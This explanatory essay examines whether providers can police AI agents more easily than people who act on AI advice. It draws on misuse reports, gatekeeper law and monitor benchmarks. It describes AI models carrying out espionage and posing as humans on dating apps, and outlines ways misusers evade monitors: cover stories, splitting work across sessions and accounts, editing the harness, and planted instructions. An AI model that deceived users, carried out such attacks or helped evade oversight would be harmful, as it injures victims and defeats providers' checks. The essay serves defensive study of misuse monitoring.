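# Seeing and Stopping Harm: AI Agents That Act and People Who Act on AI Advice

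## What is the claim that AI agents are easier to police than AI advice?

Large AI models answer questions, and since about the end of 2024 companies have also sold them as systems that carry out tasks. A person can ask such a system how to book a cheap flight, or tell it to book the flight. People with criminal aims have the same choice, and the companies that run the models try to catch them either way. One argument is that this is easier when the AI does the work itself, because the work runs through computers the companies control. When the AI only explains, a person acts on the explanation where the companies can't see.

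*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a real case in which the AI did the work. A group used AI against government and defence bodies, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its methods and targets looked to Anthropic like those of Russian state espionage. Under the direction of human operators, the AI set up phishing sites, ran commands on victims' systems, collected passwords and moved from machine to machine. Anthropic found and disrupted the activity, but the group had already stolen hundreds of gigabytes of data. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an earlier campaign by a group that the company called Chinese and state-sponsored.

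Suppose another intruder asks a chatbot how attackers trick office workers into handing over their sign-in codes. The answer reads like a page from a security course. A week later, the intruder breaks into a company's email from a laptop at home, typing every command by hand. The chatbot's maker has a record of only the question and the answer.

### The basic terms

A model is a trained program that takes in text or images and, in the systems discussed here, mostly produces text. The provider is the company that runs a model on its own or rented servers and sells access to it. In advisory use, the model gives information or plans and a person carries out the act. An agent is an AI system that works on a task over many steps using tools such as a command line, a browser or a payment service. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) contrasts "copilots", which produce content on request, with "autopilots",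 which take actions for their users.

The model inside an agent only writes text, including tool calls, which are requests to run a command, open a page or use a service. Software around the model, called the harness, carries out each request, possibly on the user's own machine, and returns the result. An agent's tools therefore limit what it can do. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 agent tools, points out that an agent can act on a malicious instruction only if it has the necessary tools, such as those for sending emails or cryptocurrency. An agent with only reasoning tools can do little beyond deceiving its user.

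There are degrees between advising and acting. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) uses a scale with five levels. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the third, humans decide which functions the system performs and the model determines how. At the fourth, the model also chooses which function to run and whether to continue. At the highest, it writes and executes new code.

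Agents also leave behind artefacts, which are things the AI makes, such as programs, that someone can later use without the AI. For example, once one of the Russian group's spying programs is on a victim's phone, it can keep running without a model.

A monitor examines the use of an AI service for signs of misuse. It can be a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories), another AI model or a human reviewer. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes monitors by what they see, whether they keep track of earlier steps, and whether they judge the content of a conversation or the actions of an agent. The last distinction is important here because a monitor built to judge an agent's actions has none to examine when a person acts on the AI's advice.

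Some customers have zero data retention, which means the provider does not keep their prompts and outputs. The provider can still monitor this traffic without storing it. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) compares this with a messaging app whose filter deletes a harmful message immediately without storing anyone's chats. An open-weight model can be run without a provider. Its developer has published its parameters, the numbers that training produced, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it unobserved.

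### The four premises

To police misuse, in this argument, is to notice it and stop it before it injures somebody. The harmful act is the step that does the injury, as distinct from planning and preparation. In the espionage case it would be the copying of a ministry's mailbox, and the research into whose mailbox to copy would be preparation. The claim then rests on four premises:

1. When an agent does the work, the harmful act passes through the provider's systems.
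2. The provider can recognise it there.
3. The provider can interrupt it in time.
4. Advice offers the provider no equal opportunity.

If all of this is true, the provider's servers are a chokepoint, a place that harmful activity must pass through and where someone can stop it.

Any of the premises can fail while the others hold. An intruder may have an agent write an attack program and then launch it by hand, so the provider sees the preparation but not the attack. For the provider, this is similar to a chatbot explaining how to write the program. Harm can also be hard to recognize because the same content can serve legitimate and harmful ends, a problem known as dual use. A company's hired security tester and a thief may run identical scans. Stopping harm in time may be hard too, because agents are fast. Chan and colleagues warn that an agent may take several consequential actions before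 any human notices, and Kolt doubts that conventional monitoring suits systems that work at such speed and scale.

The comparison with advice is the premise people are most likely to forget. Even if a provider stopped half of all harmful agent runs, we couldn't tell whether agents are the easier case without estimating how much harm the provider prevents by refusing to give advice. But the claim only requires that a provider be better able to police agents than what people do with its advice, even if its monitoring of agents is imperfect.

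### Seeing, stopping and identifying

Observability is how much of the lead-up to the harmful act the provider can record and recognise. Interruption is stopping the work before that act, by refusing a step, blocking an output or closing an account. Attribution is knowing who committed the act. Practitioners treat these separately, though discussions of agents often conflate them. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, which describes how its investigators operate, lists detection, investigation, attribution and disruption as separate steps, with attribution only "where the evidence allows". *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023), an early OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, gives monitoring, attributability and interruptibility a section each.

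A provider can have one of these powers without the others. Logs that nobody reads until after a break-in provide observability but no interruption. If a provider filters requests under zero data retention, it can block one but will have almost nothing to study later. Shavit and colleagues also raise the possibility of an automatic shutdown when warning signs, such as a rush of new jobs from unknown accounts, cross a threshold, much as stock exchanges halt trading after a steep fall. This shutdown could work before anyone understood what the jobs were for.

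Attribution is often the weakest of them. In its 2026 report, Anthropic describes a criminal case in which attackers stole a company's API key, the secret code that gives software access to an AI service, and used it for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. Every request made with a stolen key appears at first to come from the key's rightful owner. An attack's sophistication used to offer investigators a clue to who was behind it, but Anthropic now considers it an unreliable sign, because AI lets lone individuals run campaigns that once required many skilled people. A provider can still close the account, but it will not know who was using it or whether the same person has returned under another name.

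Sometimes a harm can be traced but not prevented. Shavit and colleagues suggest that the likelihood of being traced may still deter people from causing it, such as a criminal who runs an agent to scam a third party. They raise the possibility of giving each agent an identifier tied to its user. They acknowledge that some victims never deal with the agent and so have no chance to ask for its identity, as when it helps a hacker develop an attack program.

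Much of what Shavit and colleagues write about interruption concerns a user who wants to switch off an agent that has gone wrong. A malicious user wants the agent to carry on, so in cases of misuse someone else must be able to stop it. The two candidates they name are the company that operates the system and the owner of the data centre or chips it runs on.

When an AI gives advice rather than acting, the provider mainly loses the chance to intervene late. In the invented case, the provider could not have interrupted the break-in, which came a week after the chat, but its record of the chat, tied to an account, might well help the police afterwards.

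### Why the question matters

Some people who worry about AI want it to help humans decide and act rather than act for them. According to *Tool AI*, an entry on the AI and rationality forum LessWrong, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, coined the term "tool AI" and gave the example of Google Maps, which plots the route but leaves the driving to the user. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* makes a broader case for tools under "meaningful human control". Mitchell and colleagues oppose fully autonomous agents, arguing that the risks to people grow as users cede control. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own.

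In all of these proposals, an important part of the protection is a human who can decline to act on the machine's output. This helps against a machine that is mistaken or has acquired aims nobody gave it, but not against a person who wants the harm. If the claim about policing is right, the proposals also make that person somewhat harder to stop, because keeping the AI out of the act keeps the provider out of it too.

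Advocates of non-acting AI acknowledge that people could misuse it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* concedes that "further measures are needed to prevent misuse", and explains how someone might get round the design by asking the system how to build a dangerous new weapon, carrying out the step it suggests, reporting what happened and asking again. LawZero, a nonprofit whose co-president is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, announces a mathematical safety case for such a system in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). The design includes a guardrail that withholds answers it rates as too risky, but LawZero says the safety case does not by itself cover deliberate human misuse. *Keep The Future Human* observes that a rich person of ill intent can already try to hire a team of chemists to make a weapon, and that powerful tools could replace that team unless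 someone manages access to the tools.

Still, the claim counts against tool AI only on this point. A reader whose main fear is that agents will slip out of human control can accept all four premises and prefer tools anyway. Agents could also be easier to police and yet more dangerous. Chan and colleagues note that success with an agent depends less on the user's expertise, so agents may let people commit serious crimes when they could never have followed the instructions themselves. A provider might catch a larger share of the misuse and face more harm in total.

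### Where the idea comes from

The claim has no standard version and no single author. Its parts come from work on governing agents in general, most of which was about other problems.

Writing for OpenAI in 2023, Shavit and colleagues said that systems such as GPT-4 could complete only a limited range of real-world tasks. Many of their examples are accidents. In one, a user asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. They proposed that a second AI system review an agent's reasoning and actions, but noted that using the same model to monitor every output could double computing costs, while a smaller, cheaper monitor might miss the larger model's misbehaviour.

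Chan and colleagues addressed the subject in January 2024 as "visibility", meaning information about who uses agents, and where, why and how they use them. They assessed identifiers for agents, real-time monitoring and activity logs. All three depend on the fact that whoever runs an agent for its users can, by default, see its inputs and outputs. Chan and colleagues thought that a substantial share of agents would probably be hosted this way, because at the time the most capable models were available only through the companies that ran them. They added that visibility alone is not enough.

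They come closest to the claim when they say that agent activities "may be easier to monitor than human activities", because the company in the middle handles all of them. They meant this as a warning about privacy, since governments or companies could abuse that position to spy on people. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) similarly argues that agents controlled by platform companies would let those companies police their users more assertively, and it suggests agents that run on local hardware instead. The access that lets a company monitor a thief's agent also lets it monitor every other customer's.

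### The objection that providers log advice too

Chan and colleagues compare an agent with a human who acts, not with a human who acts on a chatbot's advice. One objection to extending their remark to advice is that providers can log advice too. A provider can store the question about sign-in codes in the same sort of database as an agent's tool calls, a monitor can read it, the model can refuse to answer, and the provider can close the account. Advice may even be easier to judge. A request for instructions to build a weapon comes in a single message, whereas agents plan and adapt over long sequences of actions, as Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) emphasise in *Regulating AI Agents*. Harm that an agent spreads over hundreds of ordinary-looking steps could be harder to spot than a single blunt question.

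The objection is correct about the conversation, and any version of the claim that treats chatbots as invisible to the provider is wrong. The difference is in how much the provider can see of the harmful act itself. When a chatbot gives advice, the provider's last certain chance to intervene is when it delivers the answer, and the user may not yet have chosen a victim or firmly decided to act. If an agent carries out a break-in, the provider may receive commands that identify the victim's system, and the results that system returns, while the break-in is under way.

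So the premise about advice should be read as a modest claim. A provider gets fewer chances to stop harm when a person acts on its advice than when its agent acts, and those chances come earlier and with less evidence. How many fewer depends a lot on the user. If someone asks once and leaves, the provider sees a single exchange. But someone who returns after every step to report what happened, like the weapon-builder in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, may reveal nearly as much as an agent's logs would, although the provider learns only what that person chooses to type.

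## What can a provider see and stop when AI acts, and when a person acts on its advice?

A provider can usually see more of an agent's work than of what people do with AI advice. This is mostly because a model on the provider's servers can't continue a task until it receives the result of the previous step.

### The agent loop

Suppose a thief has a stolen password for a company's file server and tells an agent to copy the payroll records. The harness, which runs on the thief's laptop, sends this instruction to the provider's servers with a list of the tools the agent may use. The model returns a tool call, perhaps a command that logs in and lists the folders. The harness runs the command on the laptop, and the company's server returns the list of folders. To get the next command, the harness must send that list to the provider, where the model processes it and requests the folder called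 "Payroll". The loop repeats until the model reports that it has finished or somebody stops it.

The provider received every request and every result, whether or not it stored them, even though no command ran on its machines. The owner of a tool sees much less, as Chan and colleagues point out. An airline can see the ticket an agent buys on its website, but not the rest of the agent's plan.

The model keeps no memory between requests, so the harness usually resends the earlier steps with each new request. Even a provider that stores nothing may therefore see much of the task whenever it checks a request. Users can get around this by starting new sessions. Anthropic describes weapons developers in northern Yemen who split their work across many sessions so that no single session revealed what they were doing.

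The thief also controls the harness, so they can change what the provider receives. They could replace the company's name with a code word, or falsely claim that the company hired them to test its security. But they can't falsify too much, because the model needs reasonably accurate results to produce a next command that works.

One tool call can also set off a lot of activity that the provider doesn't see. If the harness runs a program that copies ten thousand files, the provider may receive only the request and a line confirming that the program has finished. The provider has the program's text if the model wrote it, but may have only a file name if the thief supplied it.

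The provider can withhold an agent's next command but cannot take back one that has already run. How much this helps depends on the harm. When an agent copies files folder by folder, stopping it halfway protects the remaining folders. When the harm is a single bank transfer, the provider has to block that call, because anything it learns from the result comes too late.

Stopping one agent may not be enough either. An agent can start other agents to do parts of a job, and Chan and colleagues warned in 2024 that there were no methods for determining when one had done so. The provider receives requests from these helpers only if they use its models. The thief also still has the password, so they can log in and finish the job by hand.

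### Advice, artefacts and direct execution

Someone who wants an AI's help with a crime can ask it for advice, have it make something to use later, or have it carry out the act. Many real projects combine these kinds of help, but each kind leaves the provider with very different records.

When someone asks for advice, the provider can log the questions, the answers, the times and the account. It may infer from these what the person is planning and how much they already know. It won't know whether they carry out the plan unless they come back and say so.

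People do come back for more help when their plans go wrong. Anthropic describes an operation, apparently aligned with the Chinese government, that tried to recruit informants in Syria who might have access to Uyghur armed units. The operator did not speak Arabic, so Claude drafted messages in the local dialect, translated the replies as they arrived and advised the operator during the conversations. Although a person did the recruiting and Claude's role was close to purely advisory, the provider received the targets' words almost as an agent's log would have recorded them, because the operator needed so much help. A recruiter who spoke Arabic could have asked for a few tips on persuasion and kept the replies private.

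With an artefact, the provider may log far more of the preparation, including complete programs, test results and error messages. It may also be able to infer who the customer is, but it usually won't see anyone use the finished product.

The clearest case in Anthropic's 2026 report comes from Mali. A single subscriber, probably a consultant working with the state intelligence service, used Claude to do most of the engineering for a platform that monitors roughly 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks. One part of the platform writes an intelligence dossier on any phone number, and its warrant requirement was removed at the operator's request. This is stronger evidence of intent than most chat logs could offer. But the platform runs on the customer's own premises with a local AI model, so Anthropic will have no record if an official enters a journalist's number. Anthropic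 banned the account, which disrupted the design work, but acknowledges that the ban had no effect on the deployed system.

Articles and social media posts are artefacts too. Anthropic can sometimes detect an influence operation while people are still planning the campaign and writing the material, whereas a social media company usually sees it only once the posts are circulating. In several cases, Anthropic broke up an operation before it had found an audience. "Our visibility into these operations ends once it's live," the company writes, so its investigators used public reporting, open-source research and data from other platforms to find out what happened next. They found that one person in Bangladesh had generated at least 300 false news stories for supporters of a political party, but they could not identify all the channels that published them.

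People who make artefacts also return with problems. The developers in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket and then test-fired one. The test appears to have failed, and Anthropic reports that they returned to Claude within hours to work out why. The company therefore learned of a test that no AI provider could have watched. Providers are more likely to learn of failures than successes this way, because people have more reason to come back after a failure. The group had also built a simulation toolkit that works without Claude, so it may not need to come back next time.

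When an AI agent acts directly, the provider can log its tool calls and their results, which may identify the victim and show the harm as it happens. But the provider still has to infer whether the user has permission, and it never sees what the user does by hand. In the cyber operations that Anthropic investigated, some agents worked for hours or days with little supervision, but humans stayed heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing results and turning stolen data into money. A provider could therefore have a full record of the theft of a customer database without seeing the ransom demand that followed.

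### Providers as gatekeepers

Lawyers have long asked when it makes sense to hold one party responsible for preventing another's wrongdoing. In *Gatekeepers*, Reinier Kraakman (1986) examined gatekeeper liability, which falls on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. An auditor is a typical gatekeeper, because a company that wants to sell shares to the public needs one to verify its accounts. The auditor sees those accounts before investors do and can refuse to approve them.

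Huang, in a University of Chicago dissertation, summarises Kraakman's conditions for a suitable gatekeeper as efficacy, cost and incentive. The gatekeeper should be able to detect or stop misconduct sooner and more cheaply than the authorities can, and should have its own reason to try. Its refusal won't matter to a wrongdoer who can easily get the same service elsewhere.

An AI provider is a much more effective gatekeeper for agents than for advice, because a gatekeeper can withhold only what the wrongdoer still needs. The payroll thief needs another response from the model at every step until the files are copied, unless they take over by hand. Someone who already has a useful answer may need nothing more from the model, and Mali's intelligence service doesn't need Claude to run its platform. I think this is the best reason to believe agents are easier to police.

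American law has also relied on gatekeepers online, generally intermediaries that carry, host or index other people's content. *A History of Online Gatekeeping* credits them with making it possible to curb the worst online harms with light regulation. An AI provider is in a similar position only while the work passes through its servers. It doesn't carry or host a program that a customer has already downloaded and runs elsewhere.

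A provider that can't stop someone may still be able to report them. Huang distinguishes gatekeepers who must block wrongdoing, such as auditors, from those who must report it, such as banks that suspect money laundering. A provider that gives advice is often closer to the bank. It may recognise a user's plan in time to warn somebody, even though the user already has the information.

The cost condition is less favourable. The provider already processes every request, so it can examine the evidence more cheaply than the police could gather it. But its errors hurt honest customers. Huang cites the legal scholar Assaf Hamdani's argument that when gatekeepers can't perfectly distinguish good clients from bad, liability raises prices for everyone and drives away some of the good ones. An AI provider that often interrupted legitimate security work would have the same problem.

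An auditor wants a reputation for honesty but also wants the client's fees. Huang describes how scholars blamed this conflict for gatekeepers' failure to prevent the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. Providers that charge by the amount of text their models process have a similar conflict, since they earn more from an agent that works all night than from a person who asks three questions.

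A user refused by one provider may also be able to go to another. Van Loo (2020), in *The Revival of Respondeat Superior and Evolution of Gatekeeper Liability*, points out that a refusal to do business is a greater threat in a concentrated industry, because the wrongdoer has few alternatives. *The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo, 2020) gives an example of a weak gatekeeper. US regulators ordered Facebook to hire an outside auditor to certify its compliance with a privacy order, but if the auditor refused to sign, Facebook could hire another.

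Like Facebook, AI users can choose their provider. A criminal who needs one of the most capable models has few options, but one who can manage with an open-weight model doesn't need any provider's cooperation. Some customers switch automatically. Anthropic found that the developer of a platform for life scientists had built a mechanism to send a competitor's model the sensitive requests that Claude would refuse. Advice is probably easier to replace than a capable agent, because a textbook, a search engine or a weaker model can answer many questions but can't carry out a long task.

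Competition between gatekeepers can also make enforcement look more successful than it is. Huang argues that each gatekeeper has a reason to be visibly stricter than its rivals, because this diverts wrongdoers to them. Huang's example is banks that left Caribbean countries to reduce their risk. If AI providers behave this way, one company could close more accounts every year while total harm stayed the same.

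### A worked example

The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate the difference between having many chances to notice something and having a few.

An agent needs fifteen steps to complete a crime, and the fifteenth is the harmful act. At each of the fourteen earlier steps, the provider has a 5% chance of recognising what is happening, regardless of what it noticed or missed before. If it recognises the crime, it cuts the agent off immediately. The chance of missing all fourteen steps is 0.95 multiplied by itself fourteen times, or about 49%. The chance of stopping the crime is therefore:

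1 − 0.95^14 ≈ 51%

Another criminal gets the necessary advice in three conversations and does the work in person. If the provider again has a 5% chance of recognising the plan each time, the chance that it does so at least once is 1 − 0.95^3, or about 14%. The provider is more than three times as likely to recognise the plan when an agent carries it out, even though the monitor is no better at judging a step than a conversation. The gap in prevention could be wider, because a provider that recognises the plan only in the third conversation has already given two answers.

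The agent's 51% depends on some generous assumptions, however. The table changes them one at a time.

| Assumption about the agent | Chance of stopping the crime |
|---|---:|
| Fourteen independent chances, immediate action | 51% |
| Ten more steps run before the provider acts | 19% |
| One cover story either fools the monitor throughout or fails at once | 5% |
| Half of such work bypasses the provider | 26% |

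The delay matters because agents act quickly. If the provider becomes suspicious at step five, the harmful act falls within the next ten steps, so a warning is useful only if it comes in the first four. An agent might take ten steps in a few minutes. In one intrusion that Anthropic investigated, the attacker went from a stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. A human reviewer who checked alerts the next morning might be quick enough for somebody who asks for advice over several weeks, but not for an intrusion like this one. If the delay made no difference to the three conversations, the comparison would be 19% against 14%, which is not a decisive advantage.

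The assumption that each step is an independent chance is even harder to defend. If a monitor lets step one through because the user claims to be testing their own company's security, it will probably let step two through for the same reason. In the extreme case, fourteen checks are no better than one, and the chance of stopping the agent falls to 5%. But a cover story could also fool the monitor in all three advisory conversations. The chance of stopping the advice would then fall to 5% too, and the provider would be no more likely to stop the agent than the advice.

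Real cases should fall between these extremes, because the results of an agent's work can contradict the user's story. If a user claims to be testing their own server, the claim becomes less believable when the agent finds another company's payroll on it. A user who only asks for advice can tell the same lie without showing the provider the server. So the advantage of watching an agent depends less on how many steps it takes than on how often a step brings in new evidence.

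The last row of the table includes crimes that the provider never had a chance to see. If only half of all crimes come through its systems and it stops 51% of those, it stops about 26% of the total. The ten-step delay lowers that to about 9%. These figures count every crime equally. If the people who avoid the provider are the most skilled, the share of the damage it prevents will be smaller than the share of crimes it stops.

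### Harms that need many calls

The arithmetic supports the more general argument that a provider can police harms that require many calls to a model more easily than harms that require a few good answers. If the provider has an independent 5% chance of recognizing the harm at each of a hundred calls, it has a 99.4% chance of recognizing it at least once. A fairly poor monitor can then be enough, as long as the provider acts quickly and the user can't continue under another name.

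But this argument depends on the length of a project, and advice can take a long time too. A beginner who needs hundreds of answers to get through a difficult laboratory procedure gives the provider many more chances to notice and stop the harm than an agent that makes one fraudulent payment. A better model could give the beginner everything in three answers, or let the agent finish in four steps instead of fifteen, which would leave the provider fewer chances even if its monitor worked as well as before.

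A provider may also learn very little from a very large number of calls. Anthropic describes a studio in China that built more than twenty dating apps and had Claude play many of the people on them, while telling customers that everybody was human. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The studio's instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-playing app, and no single exchange showed the deception or how the studio made money from it. Although the AI carried out the deception itself, through the provider's servers, a monitor that judged one exchange at a time would have found almost nothing. Signs of abuse across many accounts were more useful. Most of the studio's accounts belonged to proxy networks, which hide where users are, and Anthropic says it often disrupts such accounts through its broader work against account abuse.

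The number of calls also doesn't measure how bad a miss would be. A provider that stopped nine in ten attempts at petty fraud would have prevented most of the losses, but if it stopped nine in ten attempts to build a weapon capable of killing thousands, the one it missed could matter more than all the ones it stopped.

Honest users make many calls too. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags one innocent call in a thousand, again independently. Someone who asks three questions has about a 0.3% chance of triggering a false alarm, but an agent that makes a hundred calls has about a 9.5% chance. If a provider cut off every agent after one alarm, it would interrupt nearly one in ten of these honest tasks. To avoid that, it would probably require stronger evidence before acting, but it would then miss more harmful steps.

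## How well do monitors tell harmful work from ordinary work?

A log of an agent's work can help prevent harm only if a person or program recognises the harmful work in it. This is hard because the same task can serve harmful or legitimate purposes, and because ordinary work is far more common. Recent monitors catch most of the harmful work that researchers test them on, but they also flag too much innocent work for a provider to act on every alarm.

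### Kinds of monitoring

The simplest monitor is a classifier that scores each request or answer on its own. It uses little enough compute to run on everything, but it can miss harm that only appears when many requests are put together. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues describe in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* how Anthropic ran into this problem after it let Claude operate computers in October 2024. A single request to click a button on a website looks the same whether the user is testing the site or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks.

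A monitor that reviews the whole session can judge the combined effect of the clicks. This takes more compute because the monitor rereads the earlier steps before judging the latest one, and some monitors perform poorly on long sessions. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) compared seven monitors on transcripts of up to 64 turns. Two were nearly perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones, and their short-session results did not predict the drop.

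Sumers and colleagues handle long records by summarising them in two stages. A model first condenses each exchange into a few hundred words covering what the user wanted and what happened. It then condenses hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, into a report that rates the potential harm and cites the exchanges a human should check. Anthropic staff compared the first-stage summaries with the originals and judged 96% of them accurate enough for deciding whether there was harm. The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, although these were not on its list of harms. But human reviewers have to read the reports, so the method is better suited to banning a user than to stopping a task that is already running.

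A provider can also look for patterns across accounts. Anthropic's Clio system groups similar conversations from many users. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that does something similar in real time. It scores each request, groups it with related requests from other accounts, and has a language model examine a group once enough weak signs have accumulated. The researchers tested it on simulated cyberattacks hidden among ordinary traffic, with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one. The monitor caught 65.8% of the attacks while interrupting 1.47% of the harmless conversations. At the same false-alarm rate, the best monitor that saw one conversation at a time caught 55%.

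Brown and colleagues found that this advantage narrows as the harmless traffic grows very large, and a big provider's traffic probably contains far more than 100 harmless conversations for each attack. Their monitor also caught people who repeatedly tried to talk a model out of its safety rules, because they reused similar wording across accounts, so it could help a provider police advice as well as agents. However, *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that work spread over unconnected accounts can defeat monitors that judge requests together.

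### Harmful tasks and harmful questions

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, found that monitors have more trouble recognising the misuse of agents than the misuse of AI advice. They assembled 104 malicious tasks. Half required an agent to do something harmful on a computer, such as disabling a firewall or altering a company's revenue figures. The other half were common malicious prompts, such as requests for a fake news story or instructions for making a drug. The researchers tested agents built on nine models on an isolated computer. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 90% of the harmful computer tasks, and GPT-5 completed the fewest, at 42%.

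GPT-4o and three versions of Claude Sonnet then served as monitors. They detected an average of 77% of the computer tasks. All four did better on the common malicious prompts. Claude 4 Sonnet, for example, caught about 94% of the prompts but only 76% of the computer tasks.

Tian and colleagues think the reason is that a prompt gets a single, self-contained response, while an agent's work is a series of small actions, each ambiguous. One of their agents copied a folder of photographs to another folder. This could have been a backup, but the user had told the agent to do it stealthily so that the pictures could be stolen later. A monitor given only the commands classified them as harmless, but one also given the agent's reasoning and the user's instruction detected the theft.

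Monitors usually did better when they could see the agent's reasoning. When Claude 4 Sonnet monitored an agent built on the same model, it caught 77% of the harmful computer tasks with the reasoning and 62% without it. But the monitor saw the user's instruction only when it saw the reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the reasoning and how much from the instruction. The instruction could also reveal the harm through words like "stealthily", which a careful criminal would leave out. Reasoning can also mislead a monitor. One accepted an attempt to overheat a processor as a legitimate stress test. Reasoning may also become less useful, because Forkast reports that the reasoning of OpenAI's Astra model is much harder to read than its predecessor's. Summaries of summaries improved detection by up to 13%.

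These results are evidence against the premise that a provider can recognise a harmful act when it passes through its servers. They are weaker evidence that advice is easier to police, because the study's prompts were blunt. A request for a cocaine recipe is easier to recognise than a question about how attackers trick office workers. Dual-use biology questions, which classifiers may let through, and scam conversations that look innocent are even harder to recognise.

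The agents also refused most of the common prompts, which gave the monitors a clue. But this can't explain the whole gap. The agent built on Mistral Large 2 refused only a third, yet the monitors caught 83–90% of its prompts, compared with 58–71% of its computer tasks. More seriously, Tian and colleagues give no false-alarm rate, and a monitor that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

### Catching harm at the right time

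*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, from October 2026, contains about 6,200 transcripts of agents at work, some of them harmless, and also tests at what point a monitor raises the alarm. In one group of harmful transcripts, a user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests. In the other, an outsider plants instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. The first group is more relevant to policing malicious users.

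The researchers marked a "harm window" in each harmful transcript. It starts when the agent first commits to something harmful and ends when the agent carries out the final goal. In one transcript, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25 and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68, so the window runs from message 25 to message 68. A monitor gets credit only if its first alarm falls inside the window.

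The benchmark covers 17 monitor configurations. One measure of their performance is the AUC, the chance that a monitor rates a random harmful transcript as more suspicious than a random harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect monitor scores 1. On the split-up tasks, a monitor that read the whole session and judged the agent's actions scored 0.95, and one that read the same session but judged what the requests added up to scored 0.96. On planted instructions, the monitor that judged actions scored 0.99, while the one that judged requests scored 0.52.

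A monitor that saw only the user's requests and the tool results, not the agent's messages, still scored about 0.95 on the split-up tasks. Much of the evidence may therefore have been in the user's requests, which a provider would also see if the same person asked for advice at every step. But someone who gives an agent one short instruction and leaves it to work would reveal less through requests, so the provider would depend more on the agent's actions.

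When the researchers allowed up to 10% false alarms, most monitors flagged between 78% and 96% of the harmful split-up tasks, but monitors that judged the agent's actions raised their first alarm inside the harm window in only 33–50% of cases. These figures overstate the monitors' performance because the researchers chose the alarm thresholds using the test transcripts. When they fixed the thresholds beforehand for one model, the share of well-timed alarms fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

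Nearly all the badly timed alarms were early, though. For a provider trying to stop a criminal, an early alarm is much better than a late one. An alarm at message 14 of the phishing transcript would have stopped the attack before any email went out. But an early alarm means the provider has to act on weaker evidence. The researchers inspected 21 early alarms and found that the monitor had often reacted to preparatory steps, and that in one case nothing harmful had appeared.

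Monitors also flagged transcripts in which no harm occurred because the agent refused as soon as it reached the first harmful step. With most of the models tested, monitors that judged actions flagged 28–48% of such transcripts. A provider might want to know about users who make harmful requests, but reviewers would have to spend time on these sessions as well as those in which the agent complied.

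The benchmark is artificial in several ways. A single model, Gemma 4, wrote all the agents' messages in the completed transcripts and simulated the tools. The authors warn that good results don't show how well a monitor would handle a deliberate adversary. A 10% limit on false alarms is also far too high for a large provider, which would get a million of them from 10 million harmless sessions.

### Rare misuse and false alarms

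The following example is illustrative. A provider handles 10 million sessions, of which 100 are harmful. Its monitor detects 90% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones:

- Correct flags: 0.90 × 100 = 90
- False alarms: 0.01 × 9,999,900 ≈ 100,000
- Share of flags that are correct: 90 ÷ 100,089 ≈ 0.09%, or about one in 1,100

The monitor is rarely wrong about a given session, but there are so many harmless sessions that its false alarms far outnumber the harmful sessions it catches. Catching more harmful sessions would barely help, because even if the monitor caught all 100, only one in every 1,000 flags would be correct. For half its flags to be correct while it still caught 90 harmful sessions, it could wrongly flag at most about one in 110,000 harmless sessions.

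If the provider automatically cut off every flagged session, it would interrupt about 1,100 honest users for each harmful session it stopped. It might accept that ratio if the interruption were minor, such as a refused step that the user could explain or work around. But it could not reasonably close 100,000 accounts or report their owners to the police. For harms that could kill thousands of people, it might tolerate many more false alarms.

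At five minutes per flag, human reviewers would need more than 8,300 hours to check 100,000 flags. The provider could have a second, more careful monitor check the flags first. If that monitor kept 90% of the real cases and dismissed 99% of the false alarms, reviewers would receive about 1,080 flags, 81 of them real, and could check them in about 90 hours. But the second monitor adds little if the same cover story gets past both.

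Reviewers should find an agent's flagged session easier to judge than a flagged question, because the agent's results can contradict a cover story. So agent misuse could be easier to police during review even if monitors are worse at spotting it.

*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) tested a slightly different two-stage system. Rules that take little compute select the risky-looking actions, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 examines only those before the agent can carry them out. When the model examined every action, it caught 81.5% of the unsafe runs and wrongly flagged 11.8% of the safe ones. When the rules selected the actions first, the system caught 72.8% and wrongly flagged 5.9%, while processing less than a third as much text. However, the test included only 68 safe runs, so the drop in false alarms amounted to four runs. On another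 set of 33 safe runs, the same system wrongly flagged 24%.

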